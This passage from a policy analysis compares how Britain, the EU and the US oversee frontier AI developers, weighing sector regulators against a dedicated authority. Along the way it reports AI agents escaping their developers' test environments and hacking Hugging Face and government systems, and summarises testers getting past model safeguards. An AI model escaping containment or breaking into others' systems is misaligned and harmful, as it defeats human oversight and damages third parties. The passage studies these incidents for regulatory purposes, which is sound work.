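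The regulators can be credited with little, because they had no chance to act for about three months. Information Age reported that by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI. Stricter rules for the hospitals and agencies that use AI would not have helped in this case, because the agent was OpenAI's own. A rule could have helped if it required developers to tell a named Australian authority as soon as they knew their system had entered someone else's. Enforcing that rule against a company in California would be harder than writing it, but a large developer that wants Australian customers would have some reason to comply.

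### Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents itself, so a customer could not have caused or prevented this. In Britain, no regulator's main job is to supervise how developers test their agents, and none regulates AI model hosting as a sector.

Existing regulators could deal with only part of such an incident. If personal data leaked, the organisation that held them would normally have to tell the data protection authority, which in Britain is the ICO, within 72 hours. A bank that had downloaded a model from the platform would have to check the model for tampering, as covered by the May statement on outside software, and tell its own regulators about any serious disruption. But these duties fall on the victims and their customers, and a developer whose agent breaks out of a test and harms somebody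 else can be subject to none of them.

Parliament supplied the scrutiny. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI. Her letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), put four sets of questions about the incident:

- What did it mean for the UK's approach to AI safety?
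- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and did the minister think them adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing safety controls, and how confident was it in their testing before release?
- Were voluntary commitments still enough, or was the government considering legal requirements?

Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September. The question about reporting is the most useful for sector regulators, because they would need the answer too. Suppose the model behind the agents also ran a bank's customer service and a hospital's booking system. The FCA and the MHRA would want to know which version was involved, what the agents had done and whether the developer had fixed the fault. If the developer told nobody, the regulators would learn about the fault from the news. If it voluntarily told only AISI, AISI might not be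 free to pass the details on.

Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. Clifford had accepted what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair, which she called a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. ARIA isn't a regulator, so the case isn't direct evidence about oversight. But regulators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, and a government that relies on that group for advice will keep facing such conflicts of interest.

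In the Hugging Face case, no British body had the power to demand OpenAI's records, and no regulator had the job of asking for them. This mattered more than any shortage of skill, because AISI has specialists who could have examined what went wrong if OpenAI had given them the records. More money for the thirteen regulators would not have changed this. The government's proposed power to inspect AI companies might, but it would not by itself oblige developers to report incidents, and inspectors can't investigate an incident they don't know about.

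## Dedicated technical authorities and their record

In the Hugging Face case, Britain had the specialists but not the power to get OpenAI's records. A dedicated technical authority could in principle have both. Governments have tried three arrangements. Britain's AISI tests models but has no power over the companies that make them. The European Union's AI Office employs technical staff and can fine a developer or restrict its model. The United States has a small testing centre without powers inside the Commerce Department. The department itself is a general ministry, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

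### Britain's testing institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a network. They also try to bypass the safeguards that developers add to their models. AISI does not certify models as safe, and developers can release a model regardless of what AISI finds.

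AISI is well funded compared with most regulators. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year, nearly four times the EHRC's budget, and more than 100 technical staff. According to its job advertisements that year, most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000, including basic salary and a technical allowance. The top of that range is about twice the FCA's average pay, though leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times more.

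In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess how mandatory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered by describing the voluntary system. AISI had tested more than 30 models since it began, some before release and some after, in collaboration with their developers. That is a little over one a month. If AISI spent its whole budget on testing at that rate, each model would cost about £4.4 million. The true figure must be lower because AISI also pays for research. But even £2.2 million per model would use up most of the £2.7 million fund the government created for all its regulators' AI pilots, so thirteen regulators could not each do this work.

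Developers give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release, but some were slow to allow it. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report by the Commons science committee, which found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access. In 2025 the government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do not legally bind the companies.

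When a developer cooperates fully, AISI gets far more access than a customer would. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of safeguards, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for biological misuse.

AISI has no such access to models from developers that do not cooperate. If a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model without showing it to anyone first, AISI can download it only on release, when it can no longer be recalled, whatever AISI finds. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten gaps in Britain's framework includes weak safeguards for this kind of irreversible release and a lack of controls on models that a company trains and uses internally.

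### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 staff there, but they include lawyers and people who promote AI research and investment, so the number who can test a model is much smaller. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts independent of AI providers, which the Commission has limited to 60 members. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

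The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, as The Next Web reported that month. It can act in steps:

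1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk to the whole EU, it evaluates the model itself. It can use outside experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
3. It can require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

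No British regulator has a comparable set of powers over a frontier developer, even under the critical third parties scheme in finance.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time in a major case. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

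The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers these incidents. The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory. But if the lawyers are right, it also removes much of the EU's power over an unreleased agent that escapes from a company's test and breaks into somebody else's computers. The case may depend on whether the developer was already selling the model involved.

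### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Its staff test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and develop methods that others can use. They also study foreign models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the annual funding of the UK's AISI.

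CAISI cannot compel a company to do anything. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a wider voluntary framework, under which the US government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department can also impose export controls, and on 12 June it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

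Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign countries and people. They let the department stop a product quickly, but they are poorly suited to judging whether it is safe. A licensing law would normally say what a company has to prove, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight CAISI's results carry or what another developer would have to do to avoid Anthropic's experience.

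### Hiring and keeping specialists

AISI has the best hiring record of the three. It recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. People of that standing could earn much more at a developer. They seem to come for the work and the access to models. The FCA probably could not offer these even with similar money, and a hospital regulator would also have less to interest them.

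How well AISI keeps its specialists is harder to judge, because it does not publish figures on how long they stay. AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can rename, move or close it without asking Parliament. The new government broke up AISI's parent department, DSIT, in July 2026. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that an urgent question put the government under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science. A researcher with an offer from a developer might well weigh that uncertainty along with the pay.

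The EU's AI Office, by contrast, rests on a law that ministers in one country can't undo, but it has to hire within the Commission's pay scales and procedures. It has bought in some of the expertise it needs, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. As with Advai's work for the FCA, the knowledge may leave with the contractors.

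CAISI has been the least stable. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 after the change of administration, and the centre had a new name and mission by June.

### Seeing models before release

AISI and CAISI have both tested models before the public got them, and AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which the public never got.

But Britain's access to new models now depends partly on the US government. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that the companies' consent was not enough. If so, a British law compelling developers to share their models might not have secured access sooner, since an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments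 would probably obey its own.

The AI Office is weaker before a model's release than its powers suggest. Developers must notify it within two weeks when a model crosses the computing threshold, which can happen during training. Those that signed the EU's code of practice also agreed to send it a report on each of their most powerful models by about the time of launch. Neither the notice nor the report lets the Office's staff test the model. The Office can demand access for an evaluation, but probably only to models already on the market, because of the exemption for research and testing.

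### Whether the testing changed a release

Governments and companies rarely say what a test led to, so the public record is thin. It does contain several fairly clear cases.

| When | Who acted | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | AISI and its American counterpart | Testers got past the safeguards of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic released the model anyway |
| 2025 | AISI and CAISI | Testers found ways around Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests | Anthropic redesigned part of the system |
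| 2025 | CAISI | Testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take over a session about half the time | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| June 2026 | US Commerce Department | It applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models | Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July |
| 2026 | US government | It asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited it at first |

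The testers in the first three cases had no formal powers. Their work led to repairs, some of them quick, but there is no public record of AISI or CAISI alone persuading a company to hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the accounts of the 2025 repairs, and both had reason to present themselves as cooperative. But the companies also admitted to flaws that outsiders would not otherwise have known about, which makes their accounts more believable.

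AISI's results suggest that repeated testing does some good. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time its experts needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A seven-hour task would not stop a determined expert, though it might stop most other people. AISI's testing does not explain all of the improvement, because developers were also testing their own safeguards.

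Only the American government stopped a release, and it had the legal power to do so, but that does not show the decision was right. The public record does not establish what danger the department saw in Anthropic's models or what changed in the 19 days before they became available again. A technical authority should be able to explain both.

The AI Office had held its powers for only four months by early December, so it has little record to judge. Companies may still have changed their plans because of European law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or companies' commercial plans. If the same causes delay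 as many releases in the EU, the EU's additional rules might explain about four percentage points. A delay is also not evidence that the model was made safer.

### Signs of capture

People move in both directions between the developers and the bodies that test them. Irving and Leung moved from developers to AISI, and Kelly joined Anthropic after she left the American institute. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, took advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, and Clifford accepted his role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency.

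Testers who hope to return to a developer have some incentive to be lenient with it. Past employment there is less of a concern, since a specialist who left for lower pay does not necessarily favor the company and will know which questions it would rather avoid. AISI probably cannot eliminate the problem, because it recruits from the same small group as the developers. It could reduce it by requiring a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested, though this would make recruitment somewhat harder.

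AISI's dependence on developers for access to their models may matter more than careers. If AISI published something that badly embarrassed a developer, the developer could delay or limit access to its next model. AISI would then know less about the technology, and the developer would lose a free, expert test. Since both sides know this, AISI might soften a finding without being asked. The committee of MPs was concerned about what would happen when the government and a company assess a model differently, and the voluntary arrangements don't settle that.

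AISI's published record gives some reassurance that it has not been captured. It has reported weaknesses in every system it tested and published evidence of what Mythos could do in an attack. A fully captured institute would have been unlikely to do either. However, outsiders cannot see what AISI chose not to publish. Regular scrutiny by Parliament would help, but it has not gone smoothly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that a July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. This looks more like a busy or cautious body than a captured one, but a regulator set up by law would usually have to account to Parliament at fixed intervals.

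CAISI is supposed to test American companies' models and also defend those companies' interests abroad, and these duties conflict. The second duty dates from when the Commerce Department renamed the centre and asked it to guard against what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The June order shows that the department was still willing to act against a leading American company.

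In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar complaint about the AI Office, objecting that large developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice. The Office needed the developers to explain what was technically possible and wanted them to sign the code. Its planned investigations will be an early test of whether that closeness made it reluctant to enforce the rules.

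### Britain's October 2026 measures

By the autumn, ministers were under pressure to give Britain some of the powers that the EU and the United States already had. AI agents built by American developers had reportedly attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. But Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owner, but copyright law does not ban it from developing the model.

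Copyright law would be little help against foreign developers. The photo agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The government turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents, and extends them to more companies, including data centres. In early September, ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to Howse (2026), *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

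On 12 October the government announced that it would consider using the Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI risks, including autonomous systems escaping human control. It would also look at how organisations should identify and report near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

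Near-miss reporting would avoid the problem with Australia's threshold of serious harm. If one in 20 break-ins by AI agents did serious harm, a rule that covers only serious harm would leave the authorities unaware of the other 19. Those might have the same cause, and the authorities could learn from them before serious harm occurs. Aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses for decades for this reason. As the Medicare breach showed, the duty to report would have to apply to developers too.

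Most of the announcement was about things the government would explore. Narayan also advised developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to stop them.

### Who would use the new powers

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a recurrence. Smith, who opposes the clause, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Both descriptions could be right, because a clause with a narrow purpose can still give ministers wide powers.

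The clause would reach developers indirectly. Smith writes that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both come within the Bill's scope as critical suppliers. This resembles the critical third parties scheme in finance, which still does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

Smith reads the powers as belonging to the government, with politicians deciding on sanctions. Telecompaper reported that secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow. So ministers would hold the powers before their rules settled much of how those powers work in practice, probably including who carries out the inspections.

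Three kinds of body could carry out the inspections. Ministers could use their own officials, which would bring Britain close to the American arrangement, or they could ask AISI, which has the skills. But inspections backed by sanctions would change AISI's relationship with the developers that now show it their models voluntarily. A company's lawyers might start to limit what its engineers tell AISI's testers.

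The Bill's structure suggests oversight by sector regulators, since it relies on several of them to enforce the rules in their own industries. A developer whose model runs in power stations and hospitals could then face separate inspections of the same model by regulators with few people able to carry them out. The regulators would need AISI's help, and the rules would have to let them share their findings with it.

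Some parliamentarians proposed dividing the work differently. One amendment in the House of Lords, recorded by UK Parliament, would have replaced the sector regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Before taking over any functions, the new body would have had to report to Parliament on its staffing and on how it would keep expertise in each sector. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron to give more discretion to an existing regulator, Ofcom, which could bring a data centre of any size under the Bill if it judged that an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life.

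*Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP proposed in the Commons, would let ministers take last-resort powers to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an AI emergency. These powers would work on computers in Britain but would not stop an agent running in an American data centre, where most of the agents in the recent incidents probably were.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the Bill was still going through Parliament four days later. If Smith's reading is right, the clause would have the most effect on models that essential services already use. An unreleased model doesn't supply any power station or hospital, so a developer whose agent escaped during a test might still not have to report it in Britain, unless ministers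 write the later rules broadly enough to cover it.

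## Sector regulators, a new authority, or both: the arguments

In October 2026 ministers asked Parliament for power over AI developers without settling who would use it. That autumn two parliamentary committees favoured a new AI regulator, while ministers still preferred existing regulators. Each side makes several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

### The argument for a dedicated authority

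The argument for a new authority usually runs like this:

1. Some risks of frontier AI arise in the model, before any sector regulator sees a product.
2. Judging those risks takes rare skills.
3. It is better to pool rare skills than to copy them at thirteen regulators.
4. Sandboxes and forums have not supplied the skills.
5. So Britain needs a central body.

Some researchers hold that safety depends on where and how people use a system as well as on what the model can do. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, calls this view sociotechnical. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made a simpler version of this argument in February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that AI is a general-purpose method, more like statistics or the internet than like a medicine, and that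 the law should deal with the particular harms that follow from its use. Much of what the committee heard fits this view. Witnesses described software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for disciplinary action and scans faces in public places, and in each case much of the harm came from an organisation's decision to use software in that way.

But this reply does not cover a model that could help a stranger build a weapon, or agents that break out of their developer's own test. OpenAI's agents did this when they hacked Hugging Face, and there was no deployer or sector in that case.

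It also leaves out faults that many deployers share. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent a risk. If 200 companies built products on a model with a hidden weakness and each spent £20,000 looking for it, they would spend £4 million in total, and those that found it could only report it to the developer. Testing the model once before release would probably cost much less. So the claim holds for dangerous abilities, escapes and shared faults. These may have caused a minority of AI's harms so far, but some could cause very large ones.

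Defenders of sector regulators point out that a regulator can judge evidence it lacks the skills to produce, as the Bank of England does with trading models. Regulators can also hire technical staff, as Ofcom has. This is a good argument for a bank's fairness tests, but a weaker one for biological weapons or cyber-attack, where there is no settled method for checking a developer's work. Someone has to invent the test, find people able to attempt the task, and work out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the tester prompted it badly.

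One argument for pooling technical staff is that sharing them out would leave each regulator with too few. If ministers divided 100 of AISI's technical staff equally among the thirteen regulators, each would get seven or eight. Ministers wrote to 19 regulators about AI in January 2026, according to the Lords debate of 4 June recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), and sharing the same 100 staff among those 19 would give each about five. Five people could not cover biology, cyber-attack and the safeguards on a dozen models, let alone the products in their own sector.

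Duplicating the work has one advantage, which is that separate teams can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a strong central team misses a certain fault 10% of the time, and thirteen weak teams each miss it 80% of the time. If the weak teams worked independently, all thirteen would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). In practice they would not be independent, because they would use the same published tests, and if none of them employed a virologist, they would all miss a fault that only a virologist could find. Still, sector regulators should probably keep testing products even if a central body tests the models, since the two kinds of testing could find different faults.

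A central team would also have to decide which regulators' requests to handle first. It would probably help large regulators such as the FCA before smaller ones such as the EHRC, unless the law or its budget reserved some of its time for the smaller ones.

The record of sandboxes and forums mostly supports the critics, since regulators have learned more from them about products and law than about the technology. Defenders can reply that governments never designed these schemes to teach regulators about technology, and that new ones might do better. Ministers plan powers for sandboxes across the whole economy, and Narayan said in February that the government had not yet finished designing one such scheme, the AI Growth Lab. The Lab could pay for regulators' own staff to run some of the tests, which would teach them a good deal about applications. But no redesign would show them a frontier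 developer's unreleased model, because the firms in a sandbox are nearly always deployers and do not have one.

If all these claims are right, Britain needs a central body with technical staff, and it already has one in AISI. Narayan said that AISI's access to unreleased models was unparalleled in the world and that he had seen no reason to reform its design. He thought AISI's testing before release and regulators' enforcement afterwards were "an appropriate starting position".

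That was before the summer's breaches. The weakness in his position is that a developer can still release a model regardless of what AISI finds. This supports giving some public body power over a handful of developers, but not having the same body regulate the thousands of ordinary uses of AI.

### The argument for sector regulators

Supporters of leaving AI to existing regulators argue that harm depends on how AI is used, and that these regulators know the uses and already have legal powers. They add that a new body would take years to build, might come under the influence of a few developers, and would leave people unsure who was responsible.

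In the June debate, Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate across sectors. Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, answered that regulators understand the specific applications of AI in their sectors, the risks to consumers, and the balance between established firms and new entrants. Her argument is persuasive for finance and medicine, because a laboratory that tests models would not know that a repayment plan is unaffordable, or that a dose is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

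The argument for relying on sector regulators is less persuasive where there is none. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed to activities of central government departments that nobody directly regulates. Lawyers at the data rights agency AWO found for the institute that data protection and equality law often fail to protect people there or give them an effective remedy, Computer Weekly reported. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example from the tax authority, HMRC, which had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, they had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, and others had never taken the flight. A better model might not have helped much, because the fault lay in the travel data and in how officials relied on them.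 Seeing that took knowledge of how the AI was being used, as supporters of sector regulators would expect, but there was no sector regulator to provide it.

Nobody seems to know how many such gaps there are. In 2024, the main regulators told MPs that they were "well-placed" to deal with AI in their sectors, and the MPs welcomed the government's decision to analyse whether regulators needed new powers, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. When asked about this in February 2026, Narayan said he had not seen any single analysis of the gaps and could not say whether every regulator had reviewed its own. The claim that sector regulators already cover AI adequately therefore rests mainly on their own assurances. A central AI regulator is not the only remedy, since Parliament could give oversight of AI in benefits or policing to an existing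 body.

Existing regulators already have powers they can use, as Meta found when it launched Muse. Most of these powers apply only once a product is in use, though firms must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, compared AI to medicines, which also come from large companies and do both good and harm. She said Britain would not dream of going without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom thought the need for an AI regulator depended on whether AI was more like a drug or like electricity, a general technology that governments leave largely to the sectors where it matters most. AI is probably like both, since most uses resemble electricity but a few models might be dangerous in anybody's hands, which makes them more like drugs.

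A serious objection to a new body is the time it would take to set up. Harper warned against repeating the Online Safety Act. The government published its plans for that law in April 2019, Parliament passed it in October 2023, and Ofcom could enforce the first main duties only in March 2025, almost six years after the plans. Ofcom already existed, so a new body might take longer. Reorganisation can also leave responsibilities unsettled. Two months after abolishing the technology department, ministers admitted that parts of it still had no new department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

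But much of the delay over AI has been a choice. The government announced legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 and had not introduced it by October 2026. If a new regulator needs five or six years, that is a reason to begin early and rely on the existing regulators in the meantime. It is also a strong reason not to replace them, because every licence, open investigation and experienced supervisor would have to move at once.

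A new body would also deal with very few companies. In 2024 a House of Lords committee saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. It called for better governance against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in the technology department and regulators, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. The committee therefore thought existing regulators were vulnerable too, and experience with sandboxes suggests it was right.

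A regulator of six developers is more vulnerable to a firm withholding information than the FCA, which regulates about 50,000 firms. If one bank stops talking to the FCA, supervisors can still learn about the market from the others, but if one of six developers did the same, the regulator would lose information about a large part of the frontier. The legal power to demand models would reduce but not remove this danger, because the regulator would depend less on developers' goodwill than AISI does. Whistleblowers would also help by giving the regulator information that the company did not choose to share.

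One objection to having a central body examine models is that it could blur responsibility for how they are used. A bank whose agent misled customers might argue that government experts had passed the model, and the FCA might be tempted to agree. Medicine has a workable rule, under which a doctor who prescribes an MHRA-licensed drug to the wrong patient still answers to the General Medical Council. An AI law would have to make equally clear that a favourable test of a model does not relieve anyone who uses it of responsibility. Responsibility is already unclear, however. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that this leaves some people with no redress.

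### Four different "AI regulators"

People who call for an AI regulator have at least four quite different bodies in mind.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes the widest remit for a new regulator. Its report of 14 September 2026, which followed a 14-month inquiry with more than 70 written submissions, called for the regulator and an AI Bill. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the Bill would grade AI systems by risk. A tool for planning parties would face light rules, while a system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Developers and deployers would have to carry out due diligence according to their role and the seriousness of the risk, and the regulator could take systems off the market. It would also write codes of practice, impose sanctions and act as the central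 point of contact for concerns, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its role as a central point of contact suggests that the existing regulators would continue alongside it.

The committee would ban some practices, including software that infers people's emotions, as well as the development of very powerful systems that could escape human control. Enforcing these bans would take people with very different skills. An investigator with legal training could establish what an employer's software claims to infer, but only specialists like AISI's could judge whether a model might evade control. A regulator with both jobs would be hard to staff, and a steady flow of complaints about employers and landlords could easily crowd out its work on a few dangerous models.

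The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started from the developers. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from four developers, then from AISI and officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published its report five weeks later, on 18 November. The report recommends a new regulator, separate from AISI, and lists ten gaps in Britain's framework:

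- no definition of acceptable harms and risks
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on developers' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and a developer's internal use of its own models
- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
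- poor arrangements for liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

More staff and training at the sector regulators would help a little with redress and with checking developers' claims about their products, but hardly at all with the rest. The committee did not think a regulator would be enough either, and also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Five weeks is a short time to design an institution, and the committee describes the report as the first of a series. The report is probably a better guide to which powers are missing than to who should hold them.

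Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a lighter body. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023 and again in March 2025, would create an AI Authority to make sure that existing regulators take account of AI consistently. The authority would look for gaps in their responsibilities, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. Businesses that develop or use AI would have to appoint an AI officer and allow the auditors to inspect them. The authority would mainly coordinate other regulators. It would produce the analysis of gaps that Narayan had never seen, but none of its listed functions would let it hold back a model. The Bill also lacks government support, without which few private members' bills become law.

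The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator that would limit what developers may build. An AI Security Board would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and developers could not develop or deploy a model without making a robust safety case for it. This regulator would need the deepest expertise of the four, because it would have to judge models that do not exist yet.

### Ministers, regulators and the American debate

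The government's position has changed several times. In January 2025 it agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By June 2026 it was defending regulation at the point of use. In September Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The deadline for answering the human rights committee then passed with no commitments, Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, and the government's eventual reply stressed the role of existing regulators.

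The Prime Minister went somewhat further on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked for an international agreement under which independent experts could check that developers manage their risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and invited companies to use AISI for independent evaluations. The statement mentions no new regulator. It describes another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but does not list sector regulators. A tenth of that sum would cover the EHRC's whole budget for almost three years.

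Harper also prefers existing regulators, but he would pass a short Act obliging them to adopt common principles, balanced against their duties on growth. He praised AISI for robust testing. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took a similar view of regulation in 2024. It thought the sectoral approach was right but that the next government should be ready to legislate if any regulator's powers proved inadequate, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. The committee also worried that regulators were under-resourced compared with the big developers.

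The regulators who gave evidence in February were fairly open-minded about a new authority, even though their interest in keeping their remits might lead them to oppose a rival. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to it. Stephenson wanted the government first to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work, and accepted that weakly regulated areas such as social security might need more than that. None of the regulators asked for a central body to take over their cases.

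American writers have debated the same choice for longer, though mostly about algorithms and robots that do a single job. In *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023), Alex Engler proposes strengthening existing agencies by letting them demand the data and code behind algorithms that make important decisions, and write rules for such algorithms in their own fields. This would work well for a hiring tool or a credit score if the agencies had staff who could understand the data and code. It would do little about a general-purpose model that is not yet used in any agency's field.

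Ryan Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) proposed a small federal body of experts that would advise other agencies and, at least at first, make no rules of its own. Transport and aviation agencies, for example, could consult the same engineers about driverless cars and drones. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) went further, suggesting that a central agency might require approval of some algorithms before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. AISI could play a role close to the one Calo proposed for British regulators, but so far it has worked mostly with developers and the security agencies, and less with bank and hospital regulators.

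### Five arrangements and one bank

The table shows how far each of five arrangements could answer the five questions about the British bank's customer service agent, which runs on a rented American model. A technical adviser, like AISI, has expertise but no powers. A technical regulator has expertise and can also compel developers to give access, report incidents and hold back a model.

| Question | Sector regulators alone | With a forum | With a technical adviser | With a technical regulator | Replaced by one AI regulator |
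|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bank treat customers fairly? | Largely | Largely, with more consistent advice on overlapping laws | Largely, with help on statistics | Largely, with help on statistics | Worse at first, until it learns about lending |
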